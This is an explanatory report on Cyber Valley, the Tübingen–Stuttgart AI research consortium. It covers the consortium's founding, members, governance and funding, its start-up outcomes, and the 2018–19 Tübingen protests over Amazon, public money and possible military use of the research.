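# Cyber Valley: the Tübingen–Stuttgart AI research consortium, its funding, the 2018–19 protests and its Public Advisory Board

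## What is Cyber Valley, and how is it organised?

Cyber Valley is a research consortium for artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics in Baden-Württemberg, a state in south-western Germany. Its members are universities, research institutes, companies and the state government. The partners launched it in December 2016. Most of the research takes place in Stuttgart, the state capital, and in Tübingen, a small university town. The scientists work for the member universities and institutes, and Cyber Valley is not itself a company or an institute. The state government classes it as an "innovation campus", the official term for a state-funded cooperation between research institutions in one field. It was the first of these in Baden-Württemberg.

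### How it began

The idea for Cyber Valley came from the Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes across Germany outside the universities. *Verkübelt und verkabelt* (Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, 2023), an essay on AI in Tübingen, traces the plan for a large AI site to discussions inside the Society around 2008. The plan first led to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS), which the Society founded in 2011 with sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart. Tübingen was suitable because the new field took many of its ideas from the brain, and two older Max Planck institutes and several university institutes for biology and neuroscience already stood close together on a hill above the town. MPI-IS trained a number of people who are now professors in Tübingen, and its graduates made the first contacts with Bosch and later with Amazon. Much of the network therefore existed before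 it was named Cyber Valley.

On 15 December 2016 Winfried Kretschmann, the head of the state government, presented Cyber Valley in Stuttgart's Neues Schloss with his science minister, Theresia Bauer, and the president of the Max Planck Society, Martin Stratmann. The press release, Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Cyber Valley* (2016), quotes several of the founders, whose hopes differed somewhat. Kretschmann wanted the state, already good at building machines, to build the cleverest ones too and to attract the best minds in the field. Stratmann spoke of a training ground for young scientists and room for dialogue with the public. Volkmar Denner, then head of the engineering group Bosch, hoped the region would draw young researchers and would-be company founders. The plan accommodated all of these hopes by making Cyber Valley both an international centre for basic research and a platform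 for start-ups.

Ten years on, some founders put the economic side first. Michael Black, a director at MPI-IS, recalled in Cyber Valley's *2016* (2026) that start-ups "were always the goal" because they could support a new German economy. Bauer mainly remembered the chance to concentrate the state's AI research and make it more attractive to people from abroad, and the rector of the University of Stuttgart, Peter Middendorf, stressed robotics. Anniversary statements tend to make the past look tidier than it was, but the 2016 announcement partly supports Black's account, since it promised marketable applications as well as basic research. Florian Mayer, who now manages the consortium's company, names Silicon Valley as the model in Cyber Valley's *2021* (2026).

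### The members, and when Amazon came in

Cyber Valley now lists seven companies as founding partners: Amazon, Bosch, the carmakers BMW, Daimler (now Mercedes-Benz Group) and Porsche, the car-parts supplier ZF Friedrichshafen, and IAV, a Berlin company in the car industry. At the launch in December 2016, the state government named six: BMW, Bosch, Daimler, Porsche, ZF and Facebook. The Max Planck Society's *Go-ahead for Cyber Valley* names the same six. Neither announcement mentions Amazon or IAV.

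Ten months later, in October 2017, the Max Planck Society announced that Amazon wanted to join Cyber Valley. The company intended to pay the same contribution as the other industry partners and to open its own research centre, with 100 jobs, next to MPI-IS in Tübingen. Two directors of the institute, Black and Bernhard Schölkopf, were to support the centre as "Amazon scholars". Amazon had also just bought Body Labs, a New York company that Black had co-founded. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik explain that the consortium wanted a large American technology company because it would bring visibility, technical infrastructure and know-how, and because its presence would signal that the young network was important. The planned centre later set off the protests in Tübingen.

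Facebook's departure is harder to date. Reuters' *Amazon backs German artificial intelligence research hub* (2017) still listed the company as a backer on 23 October. The Max Planck Society's announcement that month named IAV as an example of a partner and did not mention Facebook, and the consortium's later lists of founders omit it.

In May 2025, the state's science ministry gave a third set of dates in answer to a written question from a member of the state parliament. The answer, in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beziehungen zwischen dem Cyber Valley und dem Landkreis Böblingen* (2025), lists Amazon as a partner since 1 December 2018. But it also dates the partnerships of BMW, Bosch, Daimler, Porsche and ZF to the second half of 2018, although all five had taken part in the launch. So the dates cannot show when each company first joined. They may record the signing of formal agreements,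 though the ministry did not explain them. Amazon was an early partner that the consortium later counted among its founders.

The consortium has also gained research partners. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, an applied research organisation, joined in 2019 with two Stuttgart institutes, one for industrial organisation and one for manufacturing and automation. The two institutes run a centre that helps small and medium-sized companies use AI. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen followed in 2024. It grew out of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network that scientists from several countries had called for in 2018. The Hector Foundation and the state fund the institute. The consortium is now expanding to a third city with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT).

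| Member | When it came in |
|---|---|
| State of Baden-Württemberg, Max Planck Society with MPI-IS, universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen | Launch, December 2016 |
| BMW, Bosch, Daimler, Porsche, ZF Friedrichshafen | Launch, December 2016 |
| Facebook | Launch; missing from later lists of founders |
| IAV | By October 2017 |
| Amazon | Announced in October 2017 |
| Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft | November 2019 |
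| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | 2024 |
| KIT | 2024 according to Cyber Valley, 2025 according to the ministry |

### Research groups, professorships and the doctoral school

The partners' 2016 agreement was mostly a plan to create jobs for scientists. The state, the companies and several foundations would together finance nine new research groups at first and five more later. The partners also planned ten professorships. Each of the two universities would turn two of its own chairs into "bridging" professorships with MPI-IS, the state would pay for two more at each university, and the companies would endow two chairs between them. Ten groups started work in 2018, and the universities set up more than ten new AI professorships, according to Cyber Valley's own chronicle of its first five years.

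MPI-IS and the two universities opened Cyber Valley's doctoral school, the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), in July 2017. Students at all three institutions belong to the same programme and take their doctorates in machine learning, robotics or computer vision, with supervisors drawn from all three. The founders had planned for up to 100 doctoral students. About five years after the launch, the school had 217 and had received more than 2,000 applications from around the world. The school has its own spokesperson, who comes from MPI-IS.

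### Who governs it and who speaks for it

Two bodies make decisions for the consortium. The Plenary Assembly deals with strategy and other basic questions. Under Cyber Valley's published rules, the state and the two universities together hold a third of the assembly's votes, the Max Planck Society holds a third and the seven companies hold a third. No bloc can win a vote alone, but the two public blocs can outvote industry if they agree. The assembly elects a three-person Executive Board, with one member from each bloc, to handle current business such as cooperation between the partners. In March 2022, for instance, the board admitted a regional investment company to Cyber Valley's network of investors. The published rules give Fraunhofer no votes, although it had been a partner for years by the time of this version, which lists Daimler under its newer name, Mercedes-Benz Group.

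The state and the Max Planck Society own Cyber Valley GmbH, the company that runs the network's daily affairs. Until 2021 the consortium had a head office, which the state paid for. The partners discussed replacing it with an association, a non-profit company or an ordinary limited company (GmbH), and chose the last. The state and the Society founded the company on 28 December 2021. The state holds 51 per cent of the shares and the Society 49 per cent, according to the Ministerium für Finanzen Baden-Württemberg's *Beteiligungsbericht 2025* (2026). Each fills three of the six seats on the supervisory board, which the science minister, Petra Olschowski, chairs. The universities, Amazon, Bosch and the other companies own no shares and have no seats on that board, and industry's formal influence is through the assembly.

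Cyber Valley GmbH organises events, looks after start-ups and handles public relations, but does no research. When it appointed its first managing director, Rebecca Reisch, Cyber Valley (2022) described its work as marketing, support and connecting the partners with one another and with outsiders. In October 2025 it had 15 permanent employees and four student assistants, according to its sustainability report for 2024, the *Klimawin BW Bericht 2024*. Mayer has since succeeded Reisch and legally represents the company.

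The scientists have a separate spokesperson. Black held that title in 2022, and the consortium's online directory of researchers still lists the head of his department at MPI-IS as Cyber Valley spokesperson, with deputies from both universities and from Bosch. A statement "from Cyber Valley" can therefore come from a Max Planck director or from a manager of a mostly state-owned company.

### Why its edges are vague

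It is difficult to say who belongs to Cyber Valley. In a written question in 2025, a member of parliament asked for an itemised count of its professorships. The ministry replied to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg that no professorship has a fixed institutional place in Cyber Valley. The ministry considers scientists at the partner institutions to belong if they work on AI, machine learning or robotics, even in a temporary project. Researchers from other disciplines join as AI spreads into their fields. The ministry keeps no count and could name only four professorships that the state had financed in addition to the universities' ordinary budgets, the same number it had promised at the launch.

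Cyber Valley calls itself the largest AI research consortium in Europe, and around 2022 it counted nearly 100 research groups and professorships. Because the consortium is so loosely defined, that number depends on who does the counting, and nobody can compare it fairly with the size of another centre. The loose definition also makes it hard to tell which achievements to credit to the consortium. Its chronicle includes three "clusters of excellence", large research programmes for which the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen won national funding in 2018, and the Tübingen AI Center, a joint centre of the University of Tübingen and MPI-IS that the federal research ministry chose to support. All of these involve Cyber Valley's members, but they might have come about without the consortium.

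The name "Cyber Valley" has several uses. In its self-description for event listings, the GmbH divides Cyber Valley into the innovation campus, the company and the "community". The innovation campus consists of the research institutions, with the founding companies as further partners. The community is much wider. The GmbH's partners include the energy company EnBW and the Tübingen branch of Electrolux Professional, which makes equipment for large kitchens. Neither is a member of the consortium founded in 2016.

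Links between science and industry are just as hard to survey. The ministry explained that the innovation campus signs no partnerships in its own name, but individual institutes and professors may work with companies independently. They do not systematically report these contacts to the ministry, so it does not know about them. A full list of the companies that work with Cyber Valley's researchers would have to come from the institutions.

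### What its researchers study

The University of Stuttgart's *Cyber Valley* lists the core fields as machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Machine learning develops methods that let a computer learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Computer vision applies such methods to images and film, so that a machine can recognise an object or follow a movement. Robotics adds a physical body that has to act in the world. In 2016 the founders said their common aim was to find out how animals and people manage the full cycle of perception, understanding, action and learning, and to rebuild it in artificial systems. They expected uses in self-driving cars, factories, medical diagnosis and rescue work.

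That list did not include AI safety, which is research on how to keep AI systems from causing harm, or alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither is among the GmbH's duties. The Ministerium für Finanzen Baden-Württemberg names six main tasks for the GmbH, including making the location better known, easing the founding of companies and coordinating training. The task that deals most directly with society is promoting public acceptance of the technology. The GmbH says elsewhere that it supports critical reflection on the ethical and social effects of AI, and since 2019 a Public Advisory Board has discussed such effects for some research proposals. This reflection overlaps with safety research, but the consortium has not made a technical programme for safer AI systems one of its goals.

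Several groups at the member institutions have nonetheless taken up related questions. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik point to Moritz Hardt's department at MPI-IS, Social Foundations of Computation, and to the Ethics and Philosophy Lab in Tübingen's cluster of excellence for machine learning. Cyber Valley (2026) reported that Schölkopf, who is also scientific director of the ELLIS Institute, has joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI as a member from Germany. None of this needed a decision by the Plenary Assembly, and scientists choose their own research subjects. Membership depends on the subject of the work, so a scientist at a partner institution who starts working on safety or alignment immediately counts as part of Cyber Valley.

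## Who pays for Cyber Valley, and what has the money bought?

The state of Baden-Württemberg is Cyber Valley's largest known funder. In May 2025 its science ministry gave the state parliament (Landtag) an itemised list of the state's targeted support since 2016, which adds up to about €433 million. The list covers measures that the state had approved and begun to fund by the end of 2024. The state had not yet paid out the whole sum, because some measures run for many more years (the money for professorships lasts until 2033).

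| What the state pays for | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three new buildings in Tübingen: Cyber Valley 1, 2 and 3 | 213 | 49% |
| Buildings for MPI-IS in Tübingen and Stuttgart | 64 | 15% |
| Purchase of an existing building | 23 | 5% |
| Tübingen AI Center | 30 | 7% |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | 25 | 6% |
| Additional professorships | 19 | 4% |
| Fraunhofer centre that helps companies use AI | 19 | 4% |
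| Additional research groups | 12 | 3% |
| Head office, later Cyber Valley GmbH | 10 | 2% |
| Doctoral school | 5 | 1% |
| Smaller items | 13 | 3% |

### Mostly buildings

Five construction projects and one purchase account for €300 million, or 69 per cent of the listed funding. The founders' 2016 plan was mostly about jobs for scientists, but direct funding for those jobs, through professorships, research groups and the doctoral school, comes to about €36 million, or 8 per cent. This is partly because the universities pay most of their professors from their ordinary budgets, which the list leaves out.

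State funding for Cyber Valley has grown a great deal. At the launch, the state promised more than €50 million and, at a later stage, one shared building, according to the Max Planck Society. Five years later, in December 2021, the state government put its support so far at more than €160 million in a press release reprinted by a health-industry portal, Gesundheitsindustrie BW, as *Fünf Jahre Cyber Valley*. Cyber Valley's own anniversary release, carried the same day by the science news service idw (2021), gave a figure of around €180 million. By June 2024, the state government cited more than €370 million.

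Much of the increase came from the state cabinet's decision, announced in January 2022, to spend up to €180 million on two more research and teaching buildings in Tübingen and on buying an existing one on the site. Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Weg frei für Cyber-Valley-Campus* quotes Bauer, then still science minister, as saying that Cyber Valley was bursting at the seams. Bernd Engler, then rector of the University of Tübingen, added that researchers needed offices, laboratories and computing power as well as salaries.

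The buildings have been slow to arrive. Cyber Valley 1 opened on 14 November 2025, almost nine years after the launch. It has 6,400 square metres of offices, lecture halls, exhibition space and laboratories, some of them for start-ups, according to Cyber Valley (2025). The second building, for which €75 million had been set aside, was still under construction in June 2026, when the state's building authority awarded a contract for its ventilation (*Tübingen, UNI, Innovationscampus Cyber Valley 2. BA CyVy 2.BA 4.430.1 Lüftung*, 2026, in TED, the European Union's register of public contracts). A month later, a jury chose the design for a further "start-up campus" in the same part of town, according to Cyber Valley (2026).

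Funding for Cyber Valley's running costs is now more secure. In *Förderinnovationen und Sprunginnovationen in und für Baden-Württemberg*, Scheerer and Birnstock (2025), two liberal members of the state parliament, asked the government whether its innovation campuses had enough money to produce radical inventions. The economics ministry replied that all five campuses, including Cyber Valley, now had structural funding in the state budget and could plan further ahead. It declined to say how much money would be enough.

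### What the €433 million leaves out

The list contains only state money meant specifically for Cyber Valley. It excludes the basic funding of the universities and institutes, although that funding pays for many of the people the ministry counts as part of the innovation campus.

The €433 million also leaves out federal money. The federal government has said it does not take part in Cyber Valley, but it helps to pay for the Tübingen AI Center, which shares people and premises with the consortium. *Verbindungen des Bundes zur Cyber-Valley-Initiative in Tübingen*, published in August 2020 by Hänsel, Dağdelen and other Left party members of the federal parliament, gave the federal contribution up to then as €14.7 million. The centre has had permanent funding since July 2022. It receives nearly €20 million a year from the federal research ministry and the state together, according to Gesundheitsindustrie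 BW's *Knapp 20 Millionen Euro für Kompetenzzentrum im Cyber Valley in Tübingen*. Only the state's part of that belongs in the €433 million.

The largest private sum comes from the Hector Foundation, which has promised €100 million over at least ten years for the ELLIS Institute, on condition that the state also contributed. The state is providing €25 million from 2022 to 2032, a quarter of the foundation's sum, whereas elsewhere in Cyber Valley the state gives more than private donors. Four more foundations (Carl Zeiss, Christian Bürkert, Gips-Schüle and Vector) also support the consortium, but its anniversary release does not list the amounts.

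### What the companies pay

In 2017, Amazon agreed to match the standard company contribution, which was €1.25 million over several years, meant for new research groups, according to the Max Planck Society. If all seven founding companies had paid that amount, they would have given €8.75 million, equal to about 2 per cent of the state's €433 million.

The published total is a little lower. According to idw, the industry partners were supporting the research groups with €7.5 million from 2018 to 2022, which is exactly six contributions of €1.25 million. The Cyber Valley Research Fund, the companies' shared fund for research projects, also has six contributors: Amazon, BMW, Bosch, IAV, Porsche and ZF (Cyber Valley, 2025). Daimler is not among them. It may have given its share in another form, since a Daimler fund endowed a professorship, but Bosch both paid for a professorship and contributed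 to the Research Fund.

The Research Fund holds €5 million. This is probably part of the €7.5 million, because both sums went to the same research groups. Even if the two sums are separate, the companies' total of €12.5 million would be just under 3 per cent of the state's total.

That percentage somewhat understates the companies' contribution, because their figure stops in 2022 while the state's commitments run into the 2030s. In December 2021, when the state had put in between €160 million and €180 million, the companies' €7.5 million equalled 4 to 5 per cent of that. The companies also paid for research and not for buildings. The state's list has only about €12 million for additional research groups, of which less than €1.4 million went to the groups at the two universities. So although the companies have paid for only a small part of Cyber Valley as a whole, they have paid for a good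 part of its first research groups.

Several company payments are not in the €7.5 million:

- Bosch funds a chair of machine learning in Tübingen, and the Daimler fund pays for a chair of entrepreneurship in technology and digitisation. The anniversary release puts no price on either.
- Amazon agreed to give the Max Planck Society research awards of €420,000 a year for the work of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at MPI-IS. Three years of these awards would be worth slightly more than Amazon's whole pledge to the consortium.
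- Amazon and Bosch have set up their own research sites on the campus in Tübingen. These may well have cost more than everything else the companies have paid for, but the companies spend that money on their own staff and their own projects.

The companies' contributions since 2022 are less clear. The Research Fund totalled €5 million when it opened its second round of applications, and Cyber Valley gave the same figure in 2025, so the partners do not seem to have added to it.

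### What the companies get for it

The companies cannot commission research from the fund. Under the rules in Cyber Valley's call for the second round, only the consortium's own research groups may apply. The companies and the Plenary Assembly may suggest themes, but the scientists are free to propose something else. A Research Fund Board then chooses projects for their scientific quality and originality, and the Public Advisory Board comments on their ethical and social aspects. The Research Fund Board approved eight projects in the first round and planned to decide on the second in early 2020.

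The funded projects suggest that the scientists used this freedom. At a symposium in May 2025 they presented flying robots that follow wild animals, small aircraft that learn to find rising air, models for forecasting rain, copies of human organs for medical training data, and software to help people learn musical instruments. A carmaker might find a use for some of the methods, but it probably would not have commissioned this set of projects. Still, the companies can influence research before anyone applies, because a group that hopes for money may follow a suggested theme. The call also does not name the members of the Research Fund Board, so it leaves open whether the companies have a say in the final choice.

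The rules on results are harder to establish. The call describes the projects as independent basic research but has no terms on who owns an invention or whether a company may delay a publication. The founders signed only a letter of intent at the launch, according to Universität Stuttgart's *Start des Cyber Valley Baden-Württemberg* (2016), so binding terms would have come later. The ministry listed dates for the seven partnerships, from 5 July 2018 for Daimler to 14 December 2018 for ZF, but not their terms. The companies' payments began in the same year, which makes it likelier that these dates mark signed contracts.

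Outside funders can also attach conditions to individual grants. Hänsel and colleagues pointed to papers from Tübingen that acknowledge money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The US government may reproduce and publish those papers for its own purposes regardless of copyright, but this right does not let it block publication. IARPA is not a partner of the consortium, but it funded one of the Cyber Valley research groups. So any rules the consortium has would not cover every agreement its scientists sign.

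The companies also gain benefits that have little to do with the fund, including recruitment. A company with a laboratory nearby can meet doctoral students years before they look for a job. When Amazon joined, Schölkopf said that support from the companies would help supply both science and industry with creative minds. Black said at the fifth-anniversary event that there was no better market in Germany for anyone looking for software engineers.

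Amazon has the closest tie of this kind, through its research centre and its two "Amazon scholars", Black and Schölkopf. Hänsel and colleagues noted in 2020 that Schölkopf had a second job at Amazon while he was deputy director of the publicly funded Tübingen AI Center. For the company, regular access to two leading scientists may be worth more than anything €1.25 million could buy. The institute also gains, because a scientist who might otherwise have left for a company can keep a public post. Without the contracts, it is difficult to judge whether the public side gets enough in return, and the money in the Research Fund is a poor guide.

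### The plans of 2016 and what exists now

The doctoral school had more than twice the planned number of students within about five years. The number of professorships is roughly on target. The state has paid for its four, which cost nearly €5 million each over the whole period if the €19 million in its list covers only these. The two industry chairs were also created. It is less clear what became of the four professorships that the universities were to share with MPI-IS, because Cyber Valley's chronicle does not match the new professorships to the planned positions.

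Cyber Valley has set up fewer research groups than the fourteen it planned. Its *Frequently asked questions* lists ten, half at MPI-IS and half at the universities, with others to follow, but the anniversary release of December 2021 still gave the number as nine. The planned second batch of five had not appeared after five years, although by then the state had spent or committed at least three times the sum it first promised.

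These groups also gave young scientists temporary posts, and several group leaders have since left. Cyber Valley's *Research Groups* lists one at RWTH Aachen University. At the 2025 symposium, Fabian Sinz, Tian Qiu and Falk Lieder presented work that the Research Fund had paid for, but by then they held posts in Göttingen, Dresden and Los Angeles. Such moves are normal in science and reflect well on the people Cyber Valley picked. But part of what the state and the companies paid for has left the region, although one of the consortium's aims was to attract and keep talent.

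### Start-ups and products

When asked in 2025 what Cyber Valley had achieved, the ministry said that 94 start-ups had joined the Cyber Valley network and that the Fraunhofer centre had carried out more than 180 feasibility studies since 2019. It also mentioned publications in leading journals and at leading conferences, the scientists the region had attracted, and a new network for AI in health, but gave no figures for these.

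The start-up network began in November 2019 and had 30 members two years later, 67 in June 2024 and 94 by April 2025. But a company can join without having come out of Cyber Valley. Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg's *Bald 70 KI-Ausgründungen* (2024) calls the members spin-offs in its headline, but the entry conditions it lists are broader. A start-up needs a business built around intelligent systems and some connection to Cyber Valley, and having its seat in Baden-Württemberg can be enough of a connection. The members include firms founded by AI researchers and young firms that already existed. So at most 94 member companies owe their founding to the consortium, and the true number could be far smaller.

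The ministry gave 94 both as the number of start-ups that had ever joined and as the number with which Cyber Valley GmbH currently cooperates. Either no start-up has closed or left since 2019, which would be remarkable for young technology companies, or one of the two figures is imprecise.

Some members have raised large sums from investors. NEURA Robotics raised €65 million in 2023. MARKT-PILOT, an Esslingen firm that makes software for pricing spare parts, announced a €40 million round, and the company behind Octomind, which tests other people's software, raised €4.8 million. The ministry's press release does not explain what Cyber Valley did for any of them. Investment also reflects what investors expect of a firm, and is little evidence of whether its product sells.

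The AI Incubator helps founders more directly. In this eight-week course, funded by the Carl Zeiss Foundation, researchers and other would-be founders work on a business plan with experienced entrepreneurs. The fourth group, of 25 founders, was taking part in June 2024. The number of participants who went on to start companies, and the number of those companies that survived, would be a better measure of the consortium's effect than the size of the network.

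In each feasibility study, the Fraunhofer institutes examine whether a company's idea for using AI could work. This is useful to a small firm without its own AI specialists, and a negative result may save it a good deal of money. But the ministry did not say how many of the 180 ideas became products. The state has given the centre €19 million for 2019 to 2025, more than it gave to the additional research groups.

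The state government, which is judging its own project, nonetheless rates the balance of costs and benefits as positive throughout. Its answer to parliament contains no estimate of jobs, patents, sales or tax revenue to compare with the €433 million, so readers have to take the rating largely on trust.

The press was cooler when Cyber Valley celebrated its tenth anniversary in September 2026. In the headline of *Cyber Valley feiert Jubiläum*, Stuttgarter Nachrichten called the research first-rate and products rare, and the newspaper judged the overall record mixed. On the same day, Südwest Presse's *Zehn Jahre Cyber Valley in Tübingen* reported that the state's new head of government, Cem Özdemir, had visited and seen a humanoid robot, and that Tübingen's mayor, Boris Palmer, had appealed to industry.

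The lack of products is a serious weakness if start-ups were always the goal, as Black recalls. But ten years is a short time for a centre of basic research, and many of the buildings meant to bring scientists and founders together have only just opened or are still unfinished. Some of the causes lie outside the consortium. In its reply to Scheerer and Birnstock, the economics ministry acknowledged an older finding that innovation in Baden-Württemberg tends to improve existing products and seldom creates new kinds. It added that young companies in Germany find it harder to raise large sums than their American or Asian rivals, and that those that turn to foreign investors may move abroad.

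## Why did people in Tübingen protest, and how were they answered?

Open protest against Cyber Valley began in Tübingen in July 2018, about nine months after Amazon announced its research centre there. The protesters objected to Amazon, possible military uses of AI, rising rents and how the state was spending its science money. Cultural researchers Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, who studied the dispute, judged that only a comparatively small group of residents took an active part, but had the impression that quite a few others sympathised. The group got the town talking about AI.

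### From the first rally to the occupation

The organisers, NoCyberValley, describe themselves in Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley* as a loose alliance of activists open to anyone interested. They held their first rally on 6 July 2018 "against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge". Their call to the rally, reprinted in the left-wing newspaper Junge Welt as *Dokumentiert* (2018), already contains most of the later arguments. The organisers complained that the partners had created Cyber Valley without public discussion. They expected its research to go quickly into commercial use, and they thought AI mainly offered new means of surveillance and warfare.

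Soon afterwards activists interrupted a presentation of the project by the mayor, Boris Palmer, and Bernhard Schölkopf of MPI-IS. Christoph Marischka, a political scientist who works with an anti-militarist research group, and the journalist Dominik Wetzel give the activists' side in *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz*. They write that there were no critics on the platform, so the activists heckled and made statements of their own. By October the argument had reached the university. Marischka sets a chapter of his book *Cyber Valley – Unfall des Wissens* (2020) on the evening of 16 October in the Kupferbau, the university's central lecture building.

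About 200 people marched through Tübingen on 29 November, according to *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen*, a chronology by the German peace organisation DFG-VK. After the march, students occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau. The German student federation dates the occupation to the evening of 30 November, but the 29th is more likely because the march was that day.

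The occupiers kept the hall open day and night for talks, workshops and meetings. Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning, arrived to give a lecture and found the building occupied. He recalls in Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026) that it took him a moment to realise the banners had something to do with him. He invited the protesters to speak in front of his students, and they seemed unprepared for the offer. Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the university, remembers a polite occupation, with house rules on the walls and chess in the afternoons. When she needed the room for an event on discrimination by algorithms, the students moved their sleeping bags aside.

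Over the next few weeks activists disrupted the re-election of the university's rector, Bernd Engler, and planted trees on the plot meant for Amazon. The university's leadership then agreed to a public debate between members of the alliance and Engler and two computer science professors, which took place in a packed lecture hall. Marischka and Wetzel call the debate the first time the two sides met as equals.

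The European Students' Union, which represents national student unions, also backed the protest from abroad. *BM75* (2018), the resolution of support it published on 6 December, criticised underfunding, prestige projects and the cost of housing.

Sources disagree on when the occupation ended. Cyber Valley says it ended in early December, while Marischka and Wetzel report critical lectures in the hall until shortly before Christmas. The later date seems more plausible, since DFG-VK also describes several weeks of events there. DFG-VK mentions no eviction in its chronology, although it describes police action at later protests in some detail.

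### What the occupiers demanded

People who were there disagree about whether the occupiers made specific demands. Ammicht Quinn, now spokesperson of the Public Advisory Board (PAB), says in her recollections for Cyber Valley that they made no concrete demands but voiced general fears about AI. Yet in the same text she names "Amazon not in Tübingen!" as their main demand, followed by calls for more transparency, especially about possible weapons research.

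The occupiers published a list of demands, dated 1 December 2018. According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik's summary, they wanted a say in the university's decisions, better basic funding, a strong rule against military research and more openness about externally funded projects. *Solidarität mit der Besetzung des Kupferbaus in Tübingen*, the German student federation fzs' version of the European resolution, is more specific. The federation wrote it with the occupiers' help. It lists demands for a ban on military and surveillance research and the publication of all contracts with companies, and says that the students did not oppose AI research in general. The version on the European Students' Union's own website lacks this passage, so anyone who read only that version could have missed the demands.

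Ammicht Quinn may have meant that the university could not easily grant what the students wanted, since she says it faced no concrete problems that were easy to solve. This is true of Amazon's building, because the city owned the land. But the university could have changed its own rules on military research or given students more say, so her first description is too sweeping.

### The land sale and Amazon's building

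The city had reserved a plot for Amazon on the Obere Viehweide, the hill above the town where MPI-IS and the technology park stand. In mid-December 2018 it published a council agenda that included an extension of this option (Stadt Tübingen, 2018), so the dispute moved from the university to the town hall during 2019. NoCyberValley held another rally in February and joined the Easter peace march in Stuttgart. It then started a campaign called "Amazon is not a good neighbour!", with information stalls and street theatre, and some shopkeepers put up posters against the company.

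In October, the council considered plans by a second company, Bosch, which wanted land nearby for a research campus. The Left party's councillors wanted the city to lease the land instead of selling it and to rule out military research there. They also wanted Bosch to pay union-agreed wages and half of the flats to go to people entitled to subsidised housing. Palmer replied that these conditions would end Bosch's plans at once. In a passage that Marischka and Wetzel quote, he also argued that Tübingen was the only place in Germany where world-class AI research was possible, so the city was responsible for jobs across the country.

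Engler appealed to the councillors before the vote on Amazon, warning in Universität Tübingen's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019) that researchers far beyond Germany would see a refusal as a rejection of AI research. The university was then competing for professorships under a federal programme that offered up to 30 of them to leading AI scientists from other countries.

The council voted for the sale on 14 November 2019. Protesters sang, held up signs and stood with a banner between Palmer and the councillors until police removed them. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik describe councillors torn between distrust of Amazon and the prospect of jobs. Neither they nor Marischka and Wetzel give the vote count. The Greens could not have carried the vote alone, although Marischka and Wetzel write of a "(green) majority". The party had won 14 seats with about 35 per cent of the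 votes that May, according to Stadt Tübingen's *Bekanntmachung des Ergebnisses der Wahl des Gemeinderates und der Wahl der Ortschaftsräte* (2019).

Amazon (2019) said the buyer was a developer that would construct the building by 2021 and lease it to the company, though accounts of the protest usually describe a sale to Amazon. The plans included a café, an event space and shared desks for the public. Amazon opened the centre in February 2023.

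Most of the protest faded after the vote, partly because its main aim was now out of reach and partly because of the pandemic. Three activists received penalty orders for trespassing at the council meeting. One contested his in court and lost. The court fined him €1,500 (50 daily rates of €30) on 1 December 2020, according to DFG-VK. The other two then withdrew their objections and paid.

### Public research and private profit

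The activists' economic argument was that taxpayers would pay for research and companies would profit from it. DFG-VK points out that most of the funding is public and that the companies contribute very little. Marischka and Wetzel call such an AI "ecosystem" a theme park for venture capital and see start-ups as a way to give private investors good conditions at public expense.

The critics were right about the funding shares, since the industry partners have put in only a few per cent of what the state has committed. Their suggestion that the companies direct the research was weaker, because the companies cannot commission projects from the Research Fund. Hennig remembers that he and his colleagues spent much of that winter explaining misunderstood details of research funding. DFG-VK also overstates the danger of patents when it warns that the public would lose all access to patented results.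 A patent makes an invention public, although its owner can stop others from using it or charge them for a licence.

Engler answered that industry in Baden-Württemberg, from small textile firms to large corporations, could not keep thriving without AI. If he is right, the public benefits through jobs and taxes even when a company takes the direct profit. But ten years on, Stuttgarter Nachrichten still found products rare. Neither the quick private gains that the activists predicted nor the wider benefit that Engler promised has been conspicuous.

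### Possible military use

The activist group DFG-VK expected Cyber Valley's research to end up in military products sooner or later, though it said that Cyber Valley itself develops no rifles, rockets or tanks. It pointed to computer vision, a speciality of the Tübingen researchers that both self-driving cars and autonomous drones depend on. Three of the companies involved (Daimler, ZF and Amazon) also had military customers. DFG-VK conceded that final proof would come only when it was too late.

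One activist tried to make this point in the council chamber in November 2019 by reading from a German army paper on AI. According to the paper, the key to affordable systems is using civilian research and products with both civil and military uses. Police led him out before he had finished. The passage is good evidence that the army wants to draw on civilian AI research, but it does not connect any Tübingen project to a weapon.

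The University of Tübingen has a "civil clause", the German term for a university's commitment to civilian research. Its statutes commit teaching and research to peaceful purposes, but they do not ban any particular project or source of money. The debate about the clause is older than Cyber Valley. In an activist report on an earlier discussion, Seifert (2012) contrasts a student who thought there was no military research in Tübingen with a professor who thought all good research was useful to the military. If the professor was right, a clause that restricts only the purpose of research will rarely rule out a project.

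The civil clause also binds only the university, not MPI-IS, Amazon or Bosch, so the activists wanted to extend it to the whole technology park. According to DFG-VK, all the institutions and companies involved firmly refused. DFG-VK also cites IARPA-funded research as proof that Cyber Valley scientists were willing to work with intelligence agencies despite assurances to the contrary. The grant does show that an intelligence agency thought the work worth funding. Whether the grant broke the civil clause depends on how one reads "peaceful purposes".

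State policy has since moved away from the activists' demands. In July 2025 Winfried Kretschmann, then still head of the state government, announced an innovation campus for security and defence. The campus is separate from Cyber Valley, but the science ministry was considering the University of Stuttgart, a Cyber Valley partner, as the seat of its office, mainly because of the university's strength in aerospace (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Geplanter Innovationscampus Sicherheit und Verteidigung*, 2025). The campus was to connect all interested state universities with the security services and with companies, including arms manufacturers. It was also to draw on the state's existing research priorities, which the ministry said included AI. In August 2025 the plans were not final, and the ministry gave no list of members.

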